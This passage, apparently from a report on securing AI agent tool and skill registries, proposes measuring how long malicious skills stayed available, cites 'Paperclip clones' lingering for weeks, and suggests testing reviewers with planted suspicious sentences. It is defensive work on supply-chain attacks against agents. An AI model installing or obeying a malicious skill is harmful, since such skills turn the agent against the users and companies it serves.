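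Registries could also publish how long each malicious skill or server stayed available after it turned malicious, and whether a scanner or a victim found it. The seven-day wait is based on evidence from packages. If malicious skills usually stay available for weeks, as the Paperclip clones did, the company should wait longer for skills or rely more on reading the changes.

Finally, a company could test how carefully owners read approval requests by adding a harmless but suspicious sentence to a few of them. If owners catch it less often in a long monthly review than in a short request, the company should review tool definitions separately from library updates.
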